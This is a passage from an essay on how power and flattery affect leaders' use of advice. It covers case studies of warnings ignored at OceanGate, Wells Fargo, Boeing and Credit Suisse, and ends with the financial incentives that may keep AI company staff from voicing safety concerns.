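Rewarding flatterers can also damage a leader's reputation. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often thought that leaders who granted favours to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. This gives leaders some reason to resist flattery, provided they recognise it.

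### Power and the use of advice

Confidence can also make a leader less willing to revise his first estimate. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies of this. The first covered 208 people about to start a graduate business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Those who reported more power at work, such as a say over pay and hiring, also reported more confidence. Their co-workers rated them as slightly less open to advice, although the link was significant only after the researchers controlled for other differences, including whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader. Co-workers rated people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice, so taking advice does not seem to make a leader look weak.

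In the second study, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities, saw another student's estimates and could then revise their own. Students who generally felt more powerful moved their estimates less towards the other student's, even though those were almost exactly right.

In the other two studies, researchers could test whether power was the cause because they randomly assigned people to think about having it or lacking it. In one, 254 adults guessed the value of coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. They all saw another person's guesses before giving final answers. Those who wrote about having power moved 19 per cent of the way towards the other person's guesses, compared with 28 per cent for those who wrote about lacking it and 26 per cent for those who wrote about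 meals. Those who wrote about having power were also more confident, though their first guesses were no more accurate. The experience of power seems to have raised confidence, since recalling a lack of power made little difference.

The final study, with 126 students, used advice of varying quality. The powerful group moved 19 per cent of the way towards the advice and the powerless group 25 per cent. The powerful group's final estimates of tuition fees were off by an average of $10,015, and the powerless group's by $8,748, a difference that could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.086). There is clearer evidence in what each group could have achieved. If everyone had averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, the powerful group would have reduced its average error by $1,542 and the powerless group by $498.

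These weights would be costly if the adviser knew more than the leader. In the earlier example of the battery engineer's bonus, her manager's estimate of returns had an error variance of 4 and her honest finding had one of 1. If he puts a weight w on her finding, the error variance of his final estimate is

4(1 − w)² + w²

| Weight on her finding | Error variance of his final estimate |
|---|---|
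| 0.19, as in the powerful group | 2.66 |
| 0.25, as in the powerless group | 2.31 |
| 0.80, the best weight | 0.80 |

Power makes his estimate worse, but most of the loss comes from a reluctance to use advice that people without power share.

Writing for a few minutes about an experience of power is very different from running a company for ten years, and a student has no reason to think that another student is adjusting an estimate of tuition fees to please him. A chief executive surrounded by yes-men has reason to discount what they tell him. If he can't tell which of his staff are candid, he will also discount the engineer who reports exactly what she found.

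No single study follows the whole loop from power to flattery, confidence and the neglect of advice, and it looks doubtful that flattery makes leaders seek less advice. In Park and colleagues' data, flattered chief executives sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends, and from people with a different professional background, about as often as other chief executives did. The researchers measured flattery and advice-seeking over roughly the same period, so advice-seeking might have declined later. On this evidence, flattery is more likely to affect how leaders use advice than whether they ask for it.

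### Hiring people who already agree

A leader may also avoid evidence because it could weaken his authority. In *Authority versus Persuasion*, Van den Steen (2008) models a leader and a subordinate who have the same information but start with different beliefs. The leader can use his authority to penalize disobedience, or pay for a test whose result both will see. Each expects the test to support his own view.

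Suppose the battery company's chief executive is 90 per cent sure that the September launch is right, while the head of operations is 70 per cent sure that it is wrong. The head of operations gains 100 points if he makes the correct decision about his own part of the launch. On average, he would gain 70 points by following his own judgement and 30 by following the chief executive's order, a difference of 40 points. He would lose 50 points for disobeying, so he obeys.

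The chief executive then pays for a test that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the result counts against the launch. His confidence falls only to 79 per cent, so he still wants to go ahead. The head of operations is now 84 per cent sure that the launch is wrong. He would lose 69 points by obeying, so he refuses, though he would have obeyed without the test.

Authority also fails to make people believe in the plan. In the model, a subordinate's effort is proportional to his estimate of the chance that the leader has chosen correctly, so an executive who puts that chance at 90 per cent works three times as hard on the launch as one who puts it at 30 per cent. A leader who needs that effort has more reason to try persuasion. Greater confidence can make him keener to gather evidence because he expects it to persuade his subordinates, though he does not expect it to change his own mind.

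Van den Steen notes that "hiring for fit" may often resolve the conflict between a leader's wish for compliance and his need for effort, because people who already share his beliefs will do what he wants, and work hard at it, without being ordered or persuaded. A leader can therefore have reason to hire such people even if he is not vain and does not want yes-men.

Hiring people who seem to agree can quickly produce a unanimous team. Suppose half of all qualified candidates think the cooling plate is sound, whether or not it is. The chief executive correctly judges a candidate's view 80 per cent of the time and hires only people who seem to agree with him. Of those he hires, 80 per cent do agree, so the chance that all five of his executives agree is 33 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if he had hired without regard to their views. The team's unanimous support for the launch may reassure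 a director, although it provides no evidence about the plate.

An anonymous survey of a team that agrees with its chief executive about a launch would find little fear and few hidden doubts. But the chief executive has lost the dissenting adviser who, in Che and Kartik's theory, would look hardest for evidence against the launch.

Chief executives may benefit from advice from people less similar to them. In Park and colleagues' sample, chief executives who more often sought advice from people outside their circle of friends, or from people with different professional backgrounds, changed their companies' strategies more. The advice may not have caused the change, because chief executives who already wanted to change strategy may have been more likely to seek such advice.

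### What directors owe the chief executive

The board can overrule a chief executive whose whole team agrees with him, but most of what it knows comes from that team. If he and his executives sincerely believe that the cooling plate is sound, they will leave the hot-room failures out of the board's papers without meaning to hide them.

A director who joined after the chief executive may also owe him the seat, especially if the chief executive sits on the committee that nominates directors. He can also help directors find seats on other boards. Earlier research by James Westphal and Ithai Stern, which Park and colleagues summarise, found that managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were more likely to receive his recommendation for another board on which he served. A director who counts as independent can therefore still want the chief executive's goodwill.

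Park and colleagues combined five signs of a board's independence from the chief executive, including how many outside directors had joined before him and whether someone else chaired the board. More independent boards did not reliably have less flattery, more changes of strategy or more dismissals. The researchers included this measure mainly to rule out other explanations, so the result is not a full test of whether independence helps. But it suggests that these formal signs are a poor guide to whether directors will challenge a chief executive.

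Directors who want to object may wrongly think they are alone, a case of pluralistic ignorance. In 2005 Westphal and Michael Bednar reported a survey of outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they concluded that this mistake is one reason boards may persist with poor strategies.

A hypothetical board shows how the mistake can grow from one meeting to the next. One of its nine directors doubts a battery launch and at first thinks each of the other eight has an even chance of doubting it too. She assumes that a doubter would speak up at half of all meetings, but doubters actually do so at only one in twenty. None of the other eight speaks up.

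| Meetings without an objection | Other doubters she expects | Other doubters she should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

After three meetings, she thinks that probably no more than one colleague shares her view, and her colleagues conclude the same from her silence. If she also believes she needs four allies to win a vote, she has less reason to speak after each meeting, even though nothing has made anyone more confident in the launch.

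An objection can encourage others to speak up and still harm the group. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a board member of a group called PEERS who said she was uncomfortable breaking the law. Several others quickly agreed, but the turmoil that followed between her and the other members marked the start of the group's collapse. A director who foresees such a conflict may stay quiet even if she knows that others agree with her.

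Unanimous votes do not show whether a board is weak. A chief executive who expects to lose can change or withdraw his proposal before the meeting, so a strong board may approve nearly everything it votes on, just as a timid one may. Even when a board votes against its chief executive, the decision may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

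### When a powerful chief executive helps

Chief executives differ enough that their power can help a firm as well as harm it. Park and colleagues cite two studies of American firms in which differences between chief executives explained 29 to 32 per cent of the variation in profitability. Giving a capable leader more freedom can therefore be valuable, particularly when a good idea looks odd to most people.

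Suppose the battery company could develop a new type of cell that has a 10 per cent chance of earning $1 billion and otherwise loses $50 million. On average, the project gains $55 million. If five executives must all approve it, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, the company has only about an 8 per cent chance of going ahead. A chief executive who can decide alone may go ahead whenever he thinks the odds are good enough.

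Nine out of ten such chief executives lose $50 million, and the tenth becomes famous. People who study only the tenth may conclude that great leaders ignore objections. The example supports letting one person make the final decision if the company can survive the loss. But that person still has reason to hear why the cell might fail, because better information could change the odds. The example also fits the September launch poorly, because customers whose batteries overheat would bear much of the loss.

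Power and confidence can make a leader change strategy too much as well as too little. Park and colleagues contrast their results with a 2007 study by Chatterjee and Hambrick, in which companies with more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more. Chatterjee and Hambrick attributed this to narcissists' need for attention and approval, which overconfident people do not necessarily have.

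The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive may also tell a friendly board more. A board that learns about a problem can give him better advice, but it can also use the information against him. Suppose he knows about the overheating, the board's advice would be worth 20 points to him, and he would lose 100 points if dismissed. If he expects a 10 per cent chance of dismissal for sharing the news, his average loss from dismissal is 10 points, so he tells the board. If he expects a 30 per cent chance from a tougher board, his average loss is 30 points, so he keeps the problem to himself.

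The chief executive tells the board about the overheating only if his chance of being dismissed over it is 20 per cent or less. Directors could be stricter and still learn of the hot-room failures if the head of testing also reported to them directly, because the chief executive would then no longer decide whether they found out.

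## Four corporate failures: who knew, who spoke, who acted

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, surveys and experiments in which people had little to lose. After a large corporate failure, investigators can read documents and question witnesses to work out who knew about a problem, whom they told and what happened next. This section covers four failures, at OceanGate, which ran a deep-sea submersible, the banks Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse, and the aircraft maker Boeing. In each, someone knew at least part of the problem beforehand, but the warning stopped at a different point.

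### OceanGate's Titan submersible

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way there, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who was piloting it. Titan had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. No classification society (a private body that checks vessels against technical standards) had certified it.

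The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists eight primary causes of the implosion. Seven concern the hull's design, testing, monitoring and upkeep. The other is OceanGate's workplace, where the company dismissed senior staff and let the rest fear dismissal, which made people reluctant to raise safety concerns.

David Lochridge became director of marine operations in 2016, with responsibility for the safety of crew and clients. He inspected Titan before its first trials, and on 18 January 2018 he submitted a report on 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He did not want anyone to use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day, in a two-hour meeting with Rush, the engineering director and two other colleagues, he argued for more tests of the hull. Rush recorded the conversation. "No-one is dying under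 my watch," he said, according to LBC's *OceanGate boss claimed 'No-one is dying under my watch'* (2024). He also said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but that Lochridge's approach was now the opposite of what he wanted. Four days later the company dismissed Lochridge in a letter that cited an impasse between the two men over the hull.

Rush argued that staff needed some confidence in senior management, and that not everyone at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics, according to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. His point is generally fair, since a company can't give every employee a veto over every design. But Lochridge was responsible for the safety of the people aboard, and the tests he was asking for would have given both men more information.

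In February 2018 he took his warning outside the company, filing a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency. In June OceanGate sued him, partly for sharing confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never began to investigate. He emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never reached the official he sent it to. According to GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing*, Lochridge said that OceanGate's lawyers had in effect threatened him and his wife. He withdrew the complaint in December.

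Lochridge's warning concerned Titan's first hull, not the one that imploded. Tony Nissen, the engineering director, did more than Lochridge to keep that first hull from diving to the Titanic. Lochridge recalled that Nissen had often met his concerns with hostility. But in the spring of 2019, Nissen told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve that summer's expedition, so Rush scheduled more test dives. On 29 May a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate cancelled the expedition, told customers only that the support ship had withdrawn, and dismissed Nissen in July. According to Nissen, Rush said that two directors blamed Rush for not knowing about the hull, that either Rush or Nissen had to go, and that it would not be Rush.

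OceanGate built a second hull for Titan and took passengers to the Titanic in it from 2021. The company had tested the hull in a pressure chamber, but the hull's 11 test dives had gone no deeper than 170 metres. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive. A contractor told one of OceanGate's directors about their concerns and her own about the navigation system. He told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended.

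Sensors on the hull had recorded signs of serious structural damage that season. The US Coast Guard could not determine whether OceanGate's staff failed to review the data, misunderstood them or ignored them. Three of the eight acoustic sensors had recorded nothing for several dives, and the engineering director at the time said he was unaware of the problem. Rush knew of anomalies and possible damage, but it is less clear that anyone at OceanGate understood how badly weakened the second hull was. The clearest warnings had come years earlier and were about the first hull.

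That engineering director testified that he left in early 2023 because safety "was being compromised way too much". Rush did not replace him. The Coast Guard concluded that someone in the post might have blocked the 2023 expedition or gone to the board.

OceanGate had plenty of written safeguards. Its safety manual encouraged staff to raise concerns and put a director of safety in charge of the programme, but no former employee could tell investigators who held that post. The rules also required the mission director to cancel a dive after three serious problems, but investigators found no dive cancelled for that reason. During a dive in 2021, the mission director repeatedly told the crew to release a tray of weights so that Titan could surface. Rush overruled him because there was no spare tray, and planned to leave Titan on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights came loose.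 He relented after the crew dropped the weights without losing the tray.

The board did not restrain Rush. Witnesses described its meetings as informational, and one director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, recalled that Rush did not seek much input. Rush was also the board's secretary, the chief pilot and the main investor, and several employees regarded him as the safety officer.

OceanGate was short of money. Rush advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the implosion, and the company had spent passengers' fees as they came in, so it could not easily refund them. These pressures help explain the haste, but not why Rush got into the submersible himself. He had far more at stake than the executives in most corporate failures, and he probably believed the hull was safe. This fits the evidence that power makes people more confident and less willing to use advice. It also means that a leader's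 willingness to share a risk is poor evidence that the risk is small.

### Wells Fargo's sales practices

At Wells Fargo, bad news was blocked mainly one level below the chief executive. Employees in its retail division, the Community Bank, worked under heavy pressure to sell, and some opened accounts that customers had not authorised. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million. Four of its independent directors then oversaw an investigation. A law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for it, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

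Many people at Wells Fargo knew about the misconduct, because the bank had dismissed 5,300 employees over it in five years, or about four every working day. The directors said they did not learn this number until regulators announced the penalty, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

The investigation put much of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank until two months before the fine. She "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", according to HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. She also tried to stop others from escalating investigations into sales practices and withheld from the board the number of dismissals.

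John Stumpf, the chief executive, knew something about the sales practices, and his main failure was not acting on what he had heard. The directors found him "too slow to investigate or critically challenge" the practices and thought he had failed to see how serious they were, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017).

Dismissals may even have made the problem look smaller. A branch manager who catches two employees opening false accounts can reasonably conclude that he hired two dishonest people, and his superiors may take the dismissals as proof that the bank enforces its rules. Only someone who saw the total would suspect that something about the job was producing the dishonesty. Financial Advisor reported that the investigation accused Tolstedt of ignoring the systemic nature of the abuses. An employee hotline would have added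 to the thousands of individual reports the bank already had, but the bank lacked someone outside the Community Bank who counted them and had reason to ask what they had in common.

The directors who said that nobody had told them were also judging their own conduct. Their committee included the board's chair and vice-chair and the head of its risk committee, according to the California Assembly Banking Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report mostly ignored the board's central role in the scandal. A shareholder adviser recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors. The report's account of Tolstedt may still be true, but finding that an executive hid the facts was convenient for the board. Even if she did hide them, directors who oversee a large sales force can ask how many people the bank dismisses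 for cheating and why.

The bank later took back a further $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt, bringing its total action on executives' pay to more than $180 million, according to Wells Fargo (2017). Bonuses are often paid before results are known, and recovering pay later is one way to address this. But Wells Fargo did so only after outsiders had exposed the practices, so the executives may have had little reason to expect it at the time.

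### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down automatically. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and very weak oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

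The FAA lets Boeing choose some of its own employees to judge, on the agency's behalf, whether new systems meet FAA requirements. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that some of these deputies had raised questions about the safety of MCAS that nobody answered. Others could not communicate effectively with the FAA's specialists because they had to go through Boeing's management. In these cases, the warnings got no further than Boeing's managers. The requirement to go through management resembles the closed channel in Friebel and Raith's model, but here it separated a regulator from the people who were supposed to act on its behalf.

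In an internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the company's deputies said they felt "undue pressure" from management. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists the survey in its contents under 2016, before the aircraft entered service.

Three deputies who could each hold up an unsafe design would all feel pressure only 6 per cent of the time if it fell on each of them independently. If a manager pressures the whole team at once, the figure is closer to 39 per cent, and having three deputies adds little protection. The survey result alone does not show which case is closer to the truth, how many deputies changed a decision because of the pressure, or whether deputies at another manufacturer would have given similar answers.

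FAA managers also heard warnings from their own technical experts but overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The engineers' faulty assumptions are a different problem, because people who sincerely believe a wrong assumption have no doubts to report. These assumptions called for better testing or independent review. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that the committee rejected any single cause, so it would be wrong to describe the crashes simply as a case of silenced engineers.

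### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang, and borrowed from several banks to make larger bets on shares. A bank that finances such bets asks for collateral. If a client puts up $20 for every $100 of shares, the bank loses nothing as long as it can sell them before they fall by more than 20 per cent. With $10 of collateral, it starts losing money after a fall of 10 per cent. A bank that asks for less collateral to please a client therefore takes on more risk.

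Share prices fell in March 2021, and Archegos defaulted on the 25th. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, just over half of the roughly $10 billion that Archegos's banks lost in total. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse had returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the default. That was 44 per cent of the bank's eventual loss, although keeping the collateral would not necessarily have reduced the loss by the full amount.

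Four board members hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate, and it conducted more than 80 interviews in three months. It found no evidence of fraud, but it did find that the unit dealing with Archegos had "systematically ignored" risks that the bank's systems had identified. Banks usually rely on two lines of defence: the business that takes a risk and a separate risk department that checks it. According to *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021), both failed to control breaches of the limits on Archegos.

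Credit Suisse didn't need anyone to speak up to learn that Archegos had exceeded its limits, because a bank can detect a breach by comparing a client's exposure with its limit. Fear of the boss, the usual explanation for silence, therefore does little to explain why the breaches continued. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* stresses the fear of losing the client instead. It also notes that the unit had two heads, each of whom believed that the other ran the relevant business. This resembles the voice bystander effect, except that each man left it to the other to act rather than to speak.

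Hetzner (2021) reported that senior managers did not know how much the bank had at stake with Archegos until the collapse. The warning therefore went no higher than the unit's heads and the risk managers. They had the authority to act on it, but they neither reduced the risk nor made sure that their superiors understood it.

*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a *Risk.net* analysis, questions whether that ignorance was excusable. It says American rules require the board or chief executive of a unit that deals in swaps, the contracts used for such bets, to review quarterly reports on the unit's risks. David Mathers, the bank's finance chief, was also chief executive of the units that held the Archegos trades, and he sat on the committee that was supposed to pass such information upward. The article acknowledges that nobody outside the bank knew who was responsible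 for the reports, and the investigation did not discuss the rule. If Mathers or a colleague received them, the bank's leaders had a way to learn of the risks and did not use it.

Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, a little over 1 per cent of what it had lost.

### Where each warning stopped

| Failure | Did anyone know? | Did they tell the person deciding? | Did that person act? |
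|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate, first hull | Yes, Lochridge and later Nissen | Yes, face to face | Rush dismissed Lochridge; he ordered more tests after Nissen refused approval, then dismissed him too |
| OceanGate, second hull | Partly; the sensor data indicated damage | Rush knew of anomalies, but perhaps not what they meant | No |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, as 5,300 dismissals show | The chief executive, in part; the board says it did not know the number | Stumpf acted too slowly |
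| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly; some deputies questioned MCAS, but other engineers relied on faulty assumptions | Often not, because questions went unanswered or had to pass through managers | FAA managers overruled some of their own experts |
| Credit Suisse | Yes, the bank's systems identified the risks | Heads of the unit and risk managers, yes; senior managers, no | No |

Lochridge, Nissen, the contractor, Boeing's deputies and the FAA's experts all spoke up, and Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse had recorded the problem in their own files. In none of these cases was the main problem that everyone who knew kept quiet. Nokia, where many middle managers hid what they knew, looks more like the usual picture of silence.

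Investigators will find rejected warnings more often than unspoken ones, even if unspoken ones are more common, because a rejected warning leaves a report, a recording or a lawsuit, while an unspoken one usually leaves nothing. These cases therefore don't show that silence matters less than people think. At OceanGate, rejection and silence were connected, because the remaining staff had seen what happened to Lochridge. It is unknown how many of them later noticed something and said nothing.

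### The missing successes

All these companies failed, which limits what anyone can learn from them about the causes of failure. Suppose 1,000 companies each make a risky decision and 100 of the decisions fail. Investigators study the failures and find that in 60 of them a leader had ignored a warning. To tell whether ignoring warnings made failure more likely, they would also need to know how often leaders ignored warnings in the 900 successes, which nobody investigated.

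| Successes in which a leader ignored a warning | Failure rate after an ignored warning | Failure rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 540 of 900 | 60 of 600, or 10% | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| 140 of 900 | 60 of 200, or 30% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

In the first row, ignoring a warning makes no difference to the failure rate, and in the second it is associated with a sixfold increase. The 100 failures look the same in both. Telling the two apart requires studying companies in which leaders overruled a doubter and nothing went wrong.

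We cannot even get the figure of 60 in 100 from these four companies. They are well known partly because someone warned of trouble, so they are not a fair sample of failures. Official investigations also concentrate on disasters that kill people or cost billions. A company may also lose a lot of money by dropping a sound product after a mistaken warning, but Congress will not investigate that.

### Warnings before and after the outcome

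Investigators start from the accident and look for the warning that matches it, while managers had to deal with all the warnings at once. OceanGate's staff recorded 60 problems during Titan's first two months of shallow-water tests and 27 after a single deep dive in 2019. Most had nothing to do with the strength of the hull.

Suppose one design in 50 has a fatal fault, and engineers warn against 90 per cent of faulty designs and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they would warn against 18 faulty ones and 98 sound ones. An executive who overrules every warning would be right 84 per cent of the time, and he may come to see his engineers as alarmists. But a 16 per cent chance of killing everyone aboard is far too high to accept when a test could reduce it. In October 2019 OceanGate paid $60,200, less than one passenger's fare, for five days in a pressure chamber.

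Nissen told investigators that the pressure to get Titan into the water was "100%", but denied that it had compromised safety decisions, according to ABC News' *A key employee who called the Titan unsafe will testify*. He said a company with unlimited time and money could go on testing for ever. He is right that every company has to stop testing at some point, so a decision is not reckless just because more tests were possible.

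Records made before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias, and several exist for OceanGate. In March 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice, and he saw a draft. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible, who had heard loud noises during a dive in Titan, emailed Rush that the noises suggested a defect in one area of the hull, and asked what would make him stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, but did not say what result would make him end them. The pilot found the crack 39 days after the first of those emails. By contrast, Nissen's account of his dismissal comes from testimony given after the disaster, and Rush cannot respond to it.

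### Other causes

Poor engineering and weak regulation may explain Titan's implosion as much as the treatment of dissent does. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, also studied the implosion. The summary of its report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), lists inadequate engineering, flawed analysis of the sensor data, a failure to notify rescuers of the expedition, and insufficient guidance and regulation, but not intimidation of staff.

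The US Coast Guard agrees with much of this. It found that many of OceanGate's engineers lacked the specialised knowledge the work required. The company left Titan outdoors through a Newfoundland winter and did not accept an offer of a cover for $1,750. The Coast Guard also criticised itself for having guidance on submersibles that dated from 1993 and too few experts to apply the rules consistently.

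These causes are hard to separate from the treatment of staff. OceanGate lost expertise partly because it dismissed people who objected and because others resigned. Weak regulation mattered more because nobody inside could stop Rush. When a disaster requires several conditions at once, removing any one might prevent it, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

OceanGate's two hulls allow a rough comparison, because the company and its chief executive were the same. In 2019 Nissen, the engineering director, refused his approval, Rush ordered more tests, and nobody took the cracked hull to the Titanic. In 2023 OceanGate had no engineering director, and the expedition went ahead. The company also had less money and fewer experienced staff by then, and in 2019 a pilot had found a crack that anyone could see with a flashlight. Still, Nissen's refusal had more effect than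 Lochridge's report, probably because Rush had asked for Nissen's approval.

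## Why staff at AI companies may hold back

OceanGate's engineering director could delay an expedition in 2019 because his chief executive had asked for his approval. Companies that build the most capable AI models also ask staff to raise doubts, and they employ teams to look for dangers in their products. People on those teams have the ordinary reasons for keeping quiet: they want promotion, depend on a manager's good opinion, and rarely have proof of danger before a launch. They also often own far more of their company than the battery engineer does of hers, and they work under tighter secrecy. Many joined because they believe in the company's goals.

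### What a researcher can lose

Unvested equity is stock that a company has promised an employee, which she loses if she leaves before a set date. Technology companies use it to keep their staff, often spreading the shares over four years. It also means that an employee risks losing more money if she annoys someone who can dismiss her.

Suppose an AI researcher owns $10 million in vested shares and has another $6 million that will vest at $500,000 a quarter over three years. She thinks her company should test a new model for three more months, but estimates a 2 per cent chance that she would be dismissed for objecting before the next shares vest. Another company would give her $3 million in shares over the same three years, so dismissal would cost her $3 million and her expected loss from objecting is $60,000. The battery engineer, who thought punishment five times as likely, had an expected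 loss of only $10,000.

The researcher may also lose money if she succeeds. If a delay lowers the share price by 3 per cent, her $16 million in shares falls by $480,000, so a 10 per cent chance of persuading her superiors costs her another $48,000 on average. But her shares can also give her a reason to object. If a hasty launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal that cuts the share price by 30 per cent, launching would cost her as much on average as the delay. Her shares therefore give her a financial reason to report dangers to the share price, but not dangers that fall entirely on outsiders.

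As with the battery engineer, concern for other people could outweigh these sums unless she thinks speaking up is futile. If the delay were worth $100 million to others, she would speak up if she valued each dollar of their benefit at just over 1 cent. With only a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading anyone, she would have to value it at about 60 cents. Large holdings therefore discourage speaking up most among people who already expect their superiors to ignore them.

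Resigning in protest would cost her more, because she would certainly lose her unvested shares. If she waits another quarter, she receives $500,000 instead of the $250,000 a new employer would give her. Three months later she has the same reason to wait again. A colleague whose shares have all vested doesn't have this reason to wait, and may be rich enough never to need another job.

### The 2024 exit agreements

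Employees who left OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not be sure of keeping even their vested equity. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose this equity. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April without signing, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

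An agreement like this silences people once they no longer have to fear dismissal. Colleagues who stay may also wrongly assume that a leaver who says nothing had no complaints.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that in 2023 he had signed company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. He may have signed them without noticing. Within days OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. The threat could still have had an effect even though OpenAI never carried it out, since a company has no need to act on a threat if everyone complies.

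On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and the freedom to criticise companies publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough because those protections focus on illegal activity, and the law does not yet cover many of the risks of AI.

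All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of its seven former employees gave theirs. OpenAI had already withdrawn the exit agreements by then, so removing that threat had not been enough to make its current staff comfortable criticising AI companies in public.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was planning such a sale for some of its staff in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Once a company is listed, it has less control over when employees sell their vested shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. OpenAI is likely to follow next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

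Anthropic's filings show how much its staff have at stake. On 30 September, people with options to buy its shares had $119 billion in paper gains, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees on that date. If employees hold all of the unvested $46 billion, it averages about $8.7 million each, not counting other kinds of equity.

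Individual holdings vary widely around that average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold equity worth more than $100 million and that 96 per cent hold more than $1 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity. Both estimates come from models, and both could be roughly right if newer staff have yet to earn most of their shares. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its staff have joined since. The people whose wealth makes it easiest to object are therefore a minority, and many of the others have little seniority and a lot to lose by leaving.

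Even after the listing, employees cannot sell all their shares at once. They could sell up to 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its results for fiscal 2026. Most must then commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale, and many must wait 60 days before the first one, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These plans reduce the risk of insider trading, so executives can discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly, which should help anyone who needs that information to question a decision. But staff remain exposed to the share price for months. An employee who had $10 million in shares and sold 10 per cent at once would still hold $9 million. If she then revealed a danger and the price fell by a tenth, she would lose $900,000.

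Even employees who plan to give their money away have reason to worry about the share price. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar they give. An employee who pledges $5 million directs $20 million to charity. If the company's contribution moves with the share price, a 10 per cent fall would cost the charities $2 million.

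Anthropic's founders have some protection from shareholders who dislike delays. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The founders can therefore accept an objection that would be expensive to act on more easily than most chief executives of listed companies can. If they reject it, employees have little formal power to overrule them, because employees' special shares carry votes on only a few matters.

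### The dismissals at OpenAI

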